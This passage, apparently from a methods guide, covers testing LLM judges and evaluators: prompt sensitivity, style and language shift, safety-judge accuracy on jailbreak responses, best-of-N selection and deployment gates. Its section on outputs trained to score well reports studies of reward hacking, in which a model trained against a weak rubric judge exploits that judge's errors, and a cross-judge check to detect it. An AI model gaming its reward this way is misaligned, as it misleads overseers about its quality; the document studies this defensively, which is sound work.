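The tester also needs the share of verdicts that changed, because accuracy stays the same if as many verdicts become right as become wrong. Suppose reordering the criteria made 15 verdicts on warnings wrong and corrected 4. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.02, which isn't significant after a Holm correction for the table's 12 comparisons with the prompt in use. The drop is large enough to justify labelling more cases but doesn't yet prove that the order matters.

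Switching to the best-scoring prompt would bring back the selection bias that comes from picking the best of several candidates, so that prompt would need to be retested on new cases.

### Separating an output's quality from the prompt's strictness

If a paraphrased prompt produces lower scores, the judge may have become stricter or worse at telling good outputs from bad ones. Choi and colleagues distinguish the two possibilities with the graded response model, which educational testers use to estimate students' ability from exam results.

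The model gives each output j a hidden quality θⱼ that is the same under every prompt. Each prompt variant p has a discrimination αₚ, which is how sharply its scores respond to quality, and a threshold βₚₖ for each score k. The chance that an output scores k or higher is

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αₚ(θⱼ − βₚₖ)))

Suppose an output's quality is 0.5 and a prompt has a discrimination of 2. If the threshold for a score of 4 is 0, the output has a 73% chance of scoring at least 4. If a paraphrase raises that threshold to 0.5, the chance falls to 50% for the same output. If instead the threshold stays at 0 and the discrimination rises to 4, the chance is 88%, and outputs with quality below 0 become less likely to reach 4.

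Choi and colleagues fit the model to a judge's scores under four prompts: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few words replaced by synonyms. They then diagnose each criterion in two phases.

The first phase uses no human labels. For each prompt, they group the outputs by score, measure how much the estimated quality varies within each group, and average the results. C_V is the standard deviation of this average across the four prompts, divided by its mean, and a judge passes if C_V is at most 0.10. The other measure is

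ρ = variance of estimated quality / (variance of estimated quality + average squared uncertainty)

and it must be at least 0.70. A judge that passes both moves on to the second phase, a comparison with human ratings. Choi and colleagues check whether the judge spreads outputs over as wide a range of quality as people do, and how far its whole distribution of quality estimates is from the human one.

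None of the seven models tested on text and images passed the first phase on every criterion. On news summaries, GPT-4o's C_V was 0.05 or 0.06 on three criteria but 0.29 on coherence. Qwen3-235B had about the same average C_V, but its highest value was 0.16. On images, C_V ranged from 0.16 to 1.32, so every judge failed. Their ρ on images was still between 0.80 and 0.96, even though their scores had almost no correlation with human ratings. A high ρ therefore means that a judge measures something precisely, but that may not be what people meant by quality.

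The first phase can also miss a serious change. If a paraphrase lowered every score by one point, the same outputs would still be grouped together and C_V would be zero, even though every verdict had changed. The distance in the second phase compares distributions, not individual outputs, so a judge could match the human distribution while giving high scores to the wrong outputs. A tester should also check the fitted thresholds and ordinary agreement.

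The diagnosis is more useful for suggesting repairs. In an experiment on dialogues, a more detailed rubric lowered the average C_V for all seven models, for example from 0.23 to 0.12 for GPT-4o. Choi and colleagues also recommend asking the judge to reason step by step, but adding this to the detailed rubric lowered C_V for only four models and raised it for the other three, from 0.15 to 0.33 in the case of GPT-4o-mini. Replacing a three-point scale with a five-point one raised ρ to at least 0.90, from a range of 0.57 to 0.87. A detailed rubric may also change the standard the judge applies, so the tester has to check the repaired evaluator against human labels again.

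### Changing the answer and keeping the prompt

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents free software that keeps the judge's prompt fixed and has a language model rewrite the responses it grades, much as Vishnubhotla and colleagues did with translations. The verdict should stay the same when a rewrite changes only the layout, wording or length, and reverse when a rewrite makes the response break the rubric. Testers who change prompts also need to check that verdicts reverse when they should, because an evaluator that gave every response the same verdict would pass every test of stability.

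The table shows how often four judges gave the expected verdict on FORTRESS, a benchmark of misuse and public safety.

| Judge | Mean over tests | Lowest test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.8% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 70.0% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.4% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 30% |

Llama has the highest mean, and Claude has the highest minimum. But most of the tests used about ten responses, so a single verdict may account for the difference between 50% and 60%.

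Dev and colleagues' results for student essays are weak evidence for their conclusion that layout changes do more damage than wording changes. The judges gave the expected score to between 35% and 53% of essays with a changed layout, but to only 37.5% of unaltered copies. Most of the errors on essays with a changed layout would probably have happened anyway, so a test like this needs unchanged reruns for comparison.

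The software needs human help. When it edited records of AI agents' work to introduce violations, a person had to correct 14 of the 16.

### Judging one criterion at a time

Giving the evaluator one criterion per call avoids having to choose an order for the criteria, but it requires more calls. RAND tested whether this makes grades more accurate as part of its comparison of five grading methods. In one version, the model graded a response in a single call. In the other, it checked each item on a list separately, and a program added up the results. The table gives the average error as a share of the scoring scale, so lower is better.

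| Model | Biology answers, single call | Biology answers, separate calls | DNA-ordering tasks, single call | DNA-ordering tasks, separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 | 0.060 | 0.081 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.105 | 0.131 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.041 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.045 | 0.076 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.038 | 0.086 |

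Separate calls reduced the error of the three smaller models on biology answers and increased it in every other case. There were only 48 biology answers, so most of the differences there could be due to chance, though Haiku's improvement is large. RAND suggests that smaller models struggle to handle many criteria at once. Another method, splitting a broad rubric into weighted subcriteria, did worse than a single rubric for all five models on both essays and HarmBench.

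RAND's result is a good reason not to assume that separate calls help, but it doesn't show which method is better for worst-dimension selection. RAND measured errors in the total score, where a mistake on one item can cancel a mistake on another. A method could give more accurate totals and still be worse at grading warnings. Feuer and colleagues found that scores for different criteria can merge when a judge gives them in a single reply, so a tester should try both methods and compare them on each dimension.

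### If the deployed prompt never changes

Results under other prompts matter less to a deployer who will use only one. If the evaluator has passed on every dimension with enough labels under that prompt, a failure under a wording nobody will use is not a reason to reject it.

But the choice of wording is often arbitrary. On the three datasets where Subasic and colleagues had human labels, the default prompt ranked third or fourth of five by correlation with those labels, though it was at most 0.02 behind the best. Averaging the scores from all five prompts raised the correlation to about 0.55, from between 0.42 and 0.49. Each wording seems to add its own errors, some of which cancel in the average.

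Subasic and colleagues didn't check whether running the same prompt five times would work as well. Yang and colleagues found that repeated votes by one judge tended to share errors, which gives some reason to doubt it. Going from one vote to five raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

Prompts also change often, as people add criteria, correct ambiguous sentences or adapt the format to new software. The results for the variants help the tester decide how much to retest. If no rewording has affected verdicts on dose accuracy, a modest check may be enough after a small edit. But if reordering the criteria lowered accuracy on warnings by 11 points, even a minor edit calls for a full test of that dimension.

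A provider may also retire the model. Yang and colleagues compared four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model as judges on four datasets and found no significant change in accuracy from one release to the next. Releases with similar accuracy can still give different verdicts on the same cases. The newest release also changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. A deployer who keeps the labelled cases and prompt variants can run them all on a replacement before switching.

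## Testing on the outputs the evaluator will meet in use

An evaluator with a fixed prompt can lose accuracy when the outputs it grades in use differ from those it was tested on. Researchers call this difference distribution shift. It may be only a change in how common each slice is.

Suppose an evaluator is 95% accurate on English answers and 70% accurate on Swahili ones. On a test with 90% English answers and 10% Swahili, its overall accuracy is 92.5%. If half of the answers in use are in Swahili, its overall accuracy falls to 82.5%, even though its accuracy in each language hasn't changed. A tester with a separate score for each language can predict that drop. But if a new chatbot writes English answers that the evaluator judges less accurately, the 95% figure no longer holds, and the tester can only discover this by labeling some of the new answers.

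A judge's score on one benchmark can be a poor predictor of its score on another. Norman and colleagues found that a judge's rank among 21 judges could change by as many as 14 places between benchmarks.

### New styles

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested whether safety judges give the same verdict when only the style of a response changes. They had a language model rewrite 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses, each as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. A person then labelled the rewrites without seeing the original labels, and the new labels matched the originals in at least 99% of cases for every style. The table compares the original responses with the stories.

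| Judge | Missed harm, original | Missed harm, story | False alarms, original | False alarms, story | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% | 83% | 75% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% | 70% | 63% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% | 93% | 91% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% | 92% | 90% |

The first three judges called more of both the harmful and the harmless stories safe. They therefore raised fewer false alarms, so their accuracy only partly reflected the extra harm they missed. The HarmBench classifier's rate of missed harm rose by 24 percentage points on the stories, but its accuracy fell by only 8 points. The news style doubled the classifier's rate of missed harm to 24%, while bulleted lists made little difference to any judge.

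On 50 harmful responses, the HarmBench classifier's misses rose from 6 to 18. Even under the least favourable assumption about which cases changed, McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.02, before correcting for the other judges and styles. WildGuard's misses rose from 1 to 6, which could be chance.

A tester can build a style slice in the same way, by rewriting outputs in styles that appear in the evaluator's real work. People need to relabel the rewritten outputs, because a rewrite can remove the detail that made a response harmful.

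### New authors and topics

Most evaluators will eventually grade a model that didn't exist when they were tested. The tester can prepare for this by collecting outputs from several models, including the newest available, and scoring the evaluator separately on each. The BenGER judge passed on human-written exam solutions but not on model-written ones, which shows why test outputs have to come from the same kind of source as the outputs the evaluator will grade in use.

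In *aipsy-judge* (2026), a study of judges of psychological safety in chatbots, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each write responses, and a judge from each company grades all of them, including those from its own family. Comparing the judges helps explain why one is less accurate on its own family's responses. Suppose Google's judge is 92% accurate on its rivals' responses but 80% accurate on Google's. If the other two judges are also 80% accurate on Google's responses, those responses are probably just hard to grade. If the other two are 92% accurate, the problem is how Google's judge grades its own family's responses.

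*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the largest human check of such differences for safety judges, compares four judges with 6,642 human labels. The responses came from four open-weight models given 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, either directly or through methods intended to draw out harmful answers. The main comparison uses equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each combination of model and method, so guessing would score 50%.

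The HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to direct requests and 58% of Gemma-27B's. With an average of about 137 cases per combination, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 8 points, so some of this gap may be due to chance. On average across judges, responses from smaller models were slightly harder to grade than those from larger ones.

Accuracy also varied by topic and between individual requests. On some requests the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. Keeping only the 41 requests that the judges handled best raised their average accuracy to 70%, from either 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures). Part of that gain is selection bias, because the researchers chose the requests using the same labels they used to measure accuracy.

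A different cutoff for calling a response harmful would not have solved the problem. The judge JailJudge scored a random harmful response from Llama-3.1-8B above a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on how the researchers had obtained the responses.

Another automatic judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged every response in the dataset, which removed nearly all the plain refusals. The results therefore don't show that safety judges are no better than chance in general. Suppose that 90 of every 100 responses are refusals that any judge recognises, and that a judge is right on 55% of the other ten. Its accuracy is 95.5% on a random sample and 55% on the hard cases. A developer who wants to know how often a model complies with harmful requests needs the judge to be right about the hard cases.

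People rated only 1,437 (22%) of the flagged responses harmful. They counted a response as harmful if it partly complied, even if it included warnings or its information was wrong. A judge built around a stricter definition of harm would lose accuracy for that reason alone.

The four judges are also older, specialised models, and the HarmBench classifier is built on Llama 2. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found that several general models with at least 32 billion parameters agreed well with people on basic quality and security tasks, with the best F1 score about 96%. It recommends using specialised judges only within their specialism. Nobody has shown how well those general models would judge the audit's flagged responses, so a tester can't assume that a newer judge would avoid the problem.

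Topic slices have to separate questions the evaluator has never seen from new answers to questions in its training data. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) tested judges on both, and nearly all of them did worse on the unseen questions. Testers of a fine-tuned evaluator should therefore keep some questions out of its training data entirely and test on those.

The type of task can matter more than the choice of judge. *OSReward* (2026) tests judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer or phone. The best judges agreed with human-written checks close to 90% of the time on mobile tasks, within about 6 points of that on web tasks, and much less often on desktop tasks. This order held for every judge. On desktop tasks, the judges tended to accept failed runs as successes, especially long ones, so a tester should include long failures. The human-written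 checks are imperfect, so the judges' true accuracy is probably somewhat higher.

### Choosing the best of several answers

Some systems generate several answers to a question, have an evaluator score them and return the one with the highest score. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested GPT-5 in this role on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with four answers to each. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. To measure how useful it was for choosing an answer, Landesberg calculated

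recovery = (quality of judge's choice − quality of random choice) / (quality of best choice − quality of random choice)

averaged over prompts. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%, with a 95% interval of 18.9% to 23.3%. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random choice.

A judge's scores can correlate well with answer quality even when the judge is poor at choosing between answers to the same prompt, because some prompts get better answers than others. For example, a judge that scores two answers to an easy question and two to a hard one may correctly score both easy-question answers higher, yet prefer the worse answer to each question.

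| Question | Answer | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 90 | 80 |
| Easy | B | 80 | 90 |
| Hard | C | 30 | 20 |
| Hard | D | 20 | 30 |

The correlation over all four answers is 0.95 because the judge scores both answers to the easy question high and both answers to the hard one low. But it picks the worse answer for each question, so its choices have an average quality of 50, compared with 55 for random choice and 60 for the best choice. Its recovery is therefore −100%.

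In Landesberg's data, 81% of the variance in the reference scores was between prompts. Subtracting each prompt's average from its scores removes this variance, and the remaining correlation is what matters for choosing an answer. This correlation is −1 in the example and was 0.27 for GPT-5. Landesberg estimates that it must reach about 0.4 for choosing among four answers to be worthwhile in this setting.

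Ties made matters worse. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so it gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. When it compared the two answers directly, recovery on the same pairs rose from 21% to 61%, though both figures are inflated because about 7% of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer. But in a stricter test that used four answers and accounted for computing use, direct comparison did worse than separate scores.

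A test with easy choices can hide how poorly an evaluator separates good answers. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67%, although GPT-5 was no better at separating the good answers. The test slice should therefore contain several answers per prompt that are as close in quality as those the system will generate. In a pilot with repeated answers from a single model, the overall correlation was 0.70 but recovery was only 2.2%, though this recovery figure is very uncertain because the pilot had just 24 prompts.

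Landesberg also compared five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Overall correlation ranks these judges in the same order as recovery does, while correlation within prompts swaps the second and third. A tester who used the usual measure would have picked the right judge but would not have known how much of the possible gain it would deliver. The main test used reference scores that came with the dataset, and the pilot used scores from GPT-5.2, so new human ratings could give different results.

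Selection also concentrates an evaluator's false alarms. If a safety judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses and someone generates 100 harmless responses to the same request, the judge has an 87% chance of flagging at least one, assuming its errors are independent. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the method that seemed to draw out the most harm used this kind of repeated sampling. After the researchers multiplied each reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that people confirmed, that method had the lowest rate.

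### Outputs trained to score well

Training a model against an evaluator tests the evaluator harder than using it to pick the best of several answers, because the model keeps changing in whatever way raises its score. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that some reward models did well on the benchmark and at picking answers but lagged when used for training. These reward models were poorly matched to the model being trained, either in their base model or in the prompts they had learned from.

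*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to a judge's errors during training. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or gpt-oss-120b to mark each answer against a list of criteria. Before training, GPT-4o-mini matched the majority verdict of three stronger models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while gpt-oss-120b matched it on 92% of each.

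Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three stronger models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With gpt-oss-120b, it didn't rise, staying between 15% and 28%.

Even the first of these figures is far higher than GPT-4o-mini's overall disagreement with the panel, which was 17% on medical criteria. When a judge wrongly accepts something, training rewards the model for producing more of it, so the judge's mistakes become common among the criteria it has just started to accept. The original 83% agreement rate was accurate for the untrained model's answers, but it poorly predicted the judge's agreement with the panel on the trained model's answers.

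The reference judgments here come from three models rather than people, and those models may share some of the training judge's mistakes. But the separate HealthBench test supports the result. The medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained with gpt-oss-120b kept improving.

Testers can look for some of these errors before training starts. In about 36% of the wrongly accepted cases, the answer met only part of a criterion. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a related claim in place of the required one. A tester can write answers with each fault and check whether the evaluator rejects them. For example, an answer could name a drug's side effect but omit the required advice to see a doctor.

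In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a stronger judge from another model family regrades the outputs every 20 steps during training. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, the model is probably exploiting the training judge, because a constant bias in either judge would shift all of its scores equally and couldn't make the two sets move in opposite directions. This check will miss faults that both judges have. Mahmoud and colleagues found nearly the same mix of errors in their weak and strong judges, although the weak one made about seven times as many. People should therefore label some outputs from late in training too.

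A reliable evaluator can also apply an incomplete rubric. Even with the stronger training judge, models that graded by the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while models that graded without a rubric preferred the original model's answers. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise, so the tester needs to score some of the test outputs on qualities that the rubric leaves out.

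### Languages and cultures

Multilingual tests often show large differences between languages that an average hides. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu found that five models' verdicts across 25 languages had an average Fleiss' kappa of only about 0.3. *Lost in Translation* also found substantial differences between languages for 22 judges of images and text.

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) measures a judge's accuracy without human labels. The software damages a copy of a good answer, for example by dropping sentences, changing numbers or adding repetition, and checks whether the judge prefers the original. KC tested a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B as the judge in English, Hindi, Arabic and Swahili, showing it each pair in both orders.

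*JuICE* (2026) is a harder test with human labels. Judges have to find cultural and linguistic errors in 1,050 responses about life in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, written in English or the local language. Native speakers confirmed every error in the dataset. The score is F1, which combines precision and recall.

| Test | Judge | Measure | Overall | Lowest slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
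| BabelJudge | Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy | 77% | 66% (Swahili) |
| BabelJudge | Qwen2.5-7B | Same verdict in both orders | 60.5% | 48% (Swahili) |
| JuICE | Gemini 3.1 Pro | F1 | 0.51 | 0.30 (US, in English) |
| JuICE | GPT-5.5 | F1 | 0.50 | 0.34 (US, in English) |

In Swahili, Qwen changed its verdict on more than half of the pairs when the answers swapped places. But KC used only ten original answers per language, so the results are too imprecise for choosing between judges. The damage done by the edits may also differ between languages, because one edit removes capitalised words, and Hindi and Arabic have no capital letters.

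Swahili was the weakest of KC's four languages, but it isn't the weakest in every test. In *TukaBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for African languages, judges agreed with people 80% of the time in Swahili and less than 60% in Yoruba and Igbo. A tester who used Swahili to represent African languages would miss the lower agreement in Yoruba and Igbo.

In JuICE, the lowest-scoring slice is American responses in English, which few testers would suspect. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.30 on these and 0.62 on Bengali responses. Many of the Bengali errors were plain language mistakes, while half of the American ones required cultural interpretation. People also found the American errors harder. A second native speaker confirmed 64% of the errors that the first had marked in American responses, compared with 87% in Bengali ones. The scores therefore don't show that the model understands Bangladesh better,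 and the paper itself warns against reading country scores as measures of cultural understanding.

The type of error is therefore a better dimension to test than the country. The six best judges found between 36% and 72% of plain language mistakes but only 19% to 31% of cases where a response left out essential cultural context. Gemini similarly had trouble with missing warnings in the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues. Accuracy scores almost completely obscure this problem. When judges checked individual sentences for errors, Claude Opus 4.7 was 85% accurate but found only 24% of the sentences with errors.

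JuICE may favour some judges, because earlier Gemini and GPT models helped find the errors in the dataset. No judge detected more than 48% of the errors that people found. Native speakers should therefore search for errors themselves when building a slice, rather than only check a model's suggestions.

### What tested slices can guarantee

No finite set of slices covers every output that an evaluator might meet. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, for example, notes that its results apply only to the models and methods tested. Measuring slices still lets a tester guarantee limits on the evaluator's reliability for any mixture of those slices.

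If an evaluator is at least 70% accurate on every tested slice, it is at least 70% accurate on any mixture of them, as in the least favourable mixtures used for ranking. If a share u of the outputs in use belongs to kinds that nobody has tested, the worst possible accuracy is

(1 − u) × lowest accuracy on a tested slice

With u = 10%, this is 63%. If the tester also knows how common each tested slice is and expects 87% accuracy on that mixture, overall accuracy must lie between about 78% and 88%. The lower end assumes the evaluator is wrong on every untested case. In practice the tester has only estimates, so they should use the lower confidence bound for each slice.

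The limit applies to averages such as accuracy, and to recall if the mixed cases all have the same label, but not to correlation or kappa. In the example with four answers, the correlation was −1 within each question and 0.95 overall, so mixing two measured slices gave a correlation far outside their range.

Testing two features separately does not show how an evaluator handles them in combination. Suppose an evaluator is 80% accurate in Swahili across five equally common styles. It could be right on every case in four styles and wrong on every case in the fifth. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, so the tester has to choose the combinations that are common in use or where a mistake would do the most harm.

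The limit also assumes that outputs within each slice stay the same. A slice of English medical answers from before training doesn't cover the answers the same model writes after 400 steps of training against the evaluator, even though those are also English medical answers.

A tester can estimate u, the share of outputs in actual use that are of untested kinds, by taking a random sample from that use and sorting it by language, author, style and task. The tester can't estimate how well the evaluator grades those untested kinds, even from its scores on the tested ones. For example, a tester who had checked OSReward's judges only on mobile and web tasks would have had no reason to expect the much lower agreement on desktop tasks.

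## Deciding whether to admit, restrict, combine or reject an evaluator

After testing, the tester has a score and a margin of error for each candidate on each dimension. They can admit an evaluator, restrict it to the work it does well, combine it with people or other evaluators, or reject it. A simple procedure has three steps:

1. Set a gate on each dimension where strength elsewhere can't make up for failure, and drop any candidate that doesn't meet it. Usami and colleagues' two gates work this way.
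2. Among the remaining candidates, choose the one with the lowest expected loss, or the highest weighted mean if nobody can estimate the costs of errors.
3. Write down which verdicts people may rely on, for which outputs, and what would end the approval.

### Gates and averages

A weighted mean lets a high score on one dimension offset a low score on another (a compensatory rule), while a set of gates requires a candidate to pass each one (a conjunctive rule).

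Suppose a health service wants an evaluator to screen 1,000 chatbot answers, of which 20 lack an adequate warning. A pharmacist will read every answer it flags. The table measures loss in units of one pharmacist review, counting only unnecessary reviews and any of the 20 answers that the evaluator fails to flag.

| Candidate | Inadequate warnings missed | Sound answers flagged | Loss if a miss costs 100 reviews | Loss if a miss costs 500 reviews |
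|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 2% | 260 | 1,220 |
| B | 8% | 15% | 307 | 947 |
| C | 6% | 40% | 512 | 992 |

A has the lowest loss if one miss is as bad as 100 reviews, and B has the lowest if one miss is as bad as 500. If the service rejects any candidate that misses more than 10% of inadequate warnings, A is ineligible and B has a lower loss than C in both cases.

A service needs a gate only when it is unsure how much harm a miss does, or when a law or professional duty forbids accepting more misses in exchange for better performance elsewhere. But with a 10% limit, an evaluator that misses 10.1% of inadequate warnings fails however good it is otherwise, and each added gate gives a good evaluator another chance to fail by bad luck. Dimensions on which some weakness is tolerable therefore belong in the average.

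### Setting a gate from the cost of errors

The evaluator saves a pharmacist from reading the answers it passes. In exchange, some inadequate warnings reach patients that the pharmacist would have caught. The exchange is worthwhile if

x × m × (1 − h) × L < p

Here x is the share of answers with an inadequate warning, m is the share of those that the evaluator misses, and h is the share that pharmacists miss. L is the harm from a missed warning, measured in reviews, and p is the share of answers that the evaluator passes.

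Suppose x is 2%, h is 3% and the evaluator flags 5% of sound answers, so p is about 93%. If missing an inadequate warning costs as much as 500 reviews, m must be below 9.6%, so the evaluator must catch more than 90% of inadequate warnings. If it costs as much as 5,000 reviews, the evaluator must catch 99%. The permitted miss rate halves if inadequate warnings are twice as common, so a slice such as questions about children may need a stricter limit.

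These figures are break-even points, so the lower confidence bound on the evaluator's score, not just the score, should exceed them. If the confidence interval includes the break-even point, the tester needs to collect more labels or narrow the evaluator's use.

The calculation also depends on what would happen without the evaluator. If nobody would otherwise check the answers, an evaluator that misses 40% of inadequate warnings could still reduce harm, as long as people don't treat a pass as proof of safety.

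### The precedent in essay scoring

Exam providers faced a similar decision long before language models became judges: when to let software mark essays. *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012) came from ETS, which runs the GRE graduate admissions test. It requires several kinds of evidence, including agreement with human scores, performance across tasks, and consequences for subgroups of test-takers.

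Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, list three limits from that framework that are now in wide use:

- The weighted kappa or correlation between software and human scores is at least 0.70.
- The software's weighted kappa with a human is less than 0.10 below the kappa between two humans.
- The software's average score is less than 0.15 standard deviations from the human average.

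The first two limits combine an absolute minimum with a maximum shortfall from human agreement. If two people agree with a kappa of 0.85, the software needs more than 0.75. If they agree at only 0.72, it still needs 0.70. The minimum was set at 0.70 because its square is about 0.5, meaning the software accounts for roughly half of the variation in scores. This minimum is a convention, and it is the same for a practice quiz as for an exam that decides who graduates.

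An overall limit can also hide unfairness to a small group. If software marks a tenth of test-takers 0.6 standard deviations too low and everyone else correctly, its overall average is off by only 0.06, within the 0.15 limit. *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018) reports notable differences between software and human averages for some demographic groups on the GRE. Each group therefore needs its own limit.

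Passing the conventional limits doesn't guarantee accurate scores either. Casabianca and colleagues examine another measure,

PRMSE = 1 − (average squared error in predicting T) / (variance of T)

where T is the average score an essay would get from many human raters. They mention one exam question on which the software had a weighted kappa of 0.86 and an average only 0.01 standard deviations from the human one, but a PRMSE of just 0.25. The software would have passed on the usual measures despite predicting T poorly.

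### Gates for the human reviewers

*MERCI Cards* (Komarla and Szymanski, 2026) proposes requirements both for AI systems and for the people who grade them. A team chooses a model by a weighted sum of its quality scores, minus penalties for cost and delay, and releases it only if its average score and its score on every dimension reach thresholds set in advance. The team can also require human reviewers to agree with each other to a level it chooses, measured for example by Krippendorff's alpha, before their scores count.

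Komarla and Szymanski tried this on software that drafts statistical evidence for defence lawyers in California. An LLM judge and three experts scored 30 reports on nine dimensions, and the judge's average score was 0.92. The team had not set limits in advance, which they acknowledge as a failing. If the minimum had been 0.80 on each dimension, the reports would have failed on comparing statistical methods (0.74) and on stating the limitations of the data (0.75).

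The judge's average score was only 0.04 above the experts', but the judge scored the reports 0.21 lower than the experts did on limitations and 0.20 higher on each of three dimensions about sample size.

Alpha among the experts was only 0.08. The team blamed an ambiguous rubric and decided to revise the system instead of releasing it. Alpha may be low partly because the experts gave nearly everything a high score on some dimensions, which lowers alpha just as rare labels lower kappa. But they clearly disagreed about the comparison of methods, where their scores had a standard deviation of 0.35.

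If the reviewers fall short of the required level, the framework lets a team rely on the judge alone. That is a poor default for approving an evaluator, because the reviewers' labels are the main evidence that its verdicts are right. The tester should leave the dimension unapproved until the labels are good enough.

### A different evaluator for each dimension

If no candidate passes every gate, one may still pass the gate for doses and another the gate for warnings. The tester can then use each for the dimension it grades well, though this requires an extra call per answer.

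MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, chose its evaluators this way. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 evaluators that each look for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student in crisis or breaking off mid-sentence. The evaluators had been raising far too many false alarms. When a second model re-examined 140,000 flagged failures, it disagreed with 94% of them.

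For each evaluator, the team chose a model, a rubric and a number of repeated runs. An evaluator with several runs flagged an output only if every run did. The team created two sets of cases and tested each setup on both. It used 2,482 ordinary and difficult cases to measure how often the evaluator raised a flag, and 570 obvious, severe failures to check whether the evaluator caught them. To pass, the four evaluators for critical problems such as student safety had to catch every severe case of their kind, and the others had to catch a share the team judged adequate. Among the setups that passed, the team preferred the one with the fewest flags, then the lowest cost, then the smallest change to the rubric.

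Flags on the larger set fell from 4,002 to 88, and their precision rose from 0.6% to 48.9%. All 21 evaluators caught all of their severe cases, whereas the worst had previously caught 73%. But precision still varied greatly between evaluators, as the table shows. Rohlfs and colleagues give the counts for the first three rows, and the last row is calculated from them by subtraction.

| Evaluator | Flags | Correct flags | Precision |
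|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed output | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| Output cut short | 14 | 14 | 100% |
| Incomplete answer | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| The other 18 together | 38 | 13 | 34% |

A caption in the paper's appendix describes the flags for incomplete answers as correct, but that would make at least 50 correct flags, and the paper reports only 43 in total.

The perfect score on severe failures is weaker evidence than it looks, because the cases were synthetic and deliberately obvious, and each evaluator had between 12 and 79 of them. Catching 12 out of 12 is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%. The team also chose its setups using the same cases on which it reported the results, and it didn't measure how many moderate failures the evaluators missed. Evaluators could miss many of those if every run has to agree. If each run has an independent 80% chance of flagging a failure, all five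 runs flag it only 33% of the time. Rohlfs and colleagues accept this because separate software moderates conversations in real time, and they warn against using the rule for real-time moderation.

The team also rewrote its rubric for flattery. The old version counted three phrases of praise close together as a failure, so it flagged warm but useful feedback. The new version also requires the flattery to be unambiguous and to dominate the response. Requiring a fault to dominate would be dangerous when checking doses, where one wrong number can cause harm, and the team didn't add that requirement to any of its four critical evaluators. A tester has to run the gates again after any rewrite, because Han and Kim found that clearer wording can make judges more consistent without making them more accurate.

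The team rejected five more evaluators that checked whether a response had followed its instructions. Even in their best setups, these evaluators flagged between 2% and 21% of the larger set. The team concluded that building a narrow evaluator for each of the most important instructions would be better.

### Routing cases to people or to a slower judge

People can take over a weak dimension. If an evaluator passes on doses but fails on warnings, a pharmacist can check only the warning in each answer. The pharmacist shouldn't see the evaluator's verdict on the warning, because it could influence the check.

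People can also take over individual cases. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* reports that software scored all 9.7 million written responses in school reading and writing tests. People rescored about 28% of them without seeing the software's score, and the human score was final. The rescored responses were a random 10%, those with unusual features, and those on which the software's confidence was in the lowest tenth.

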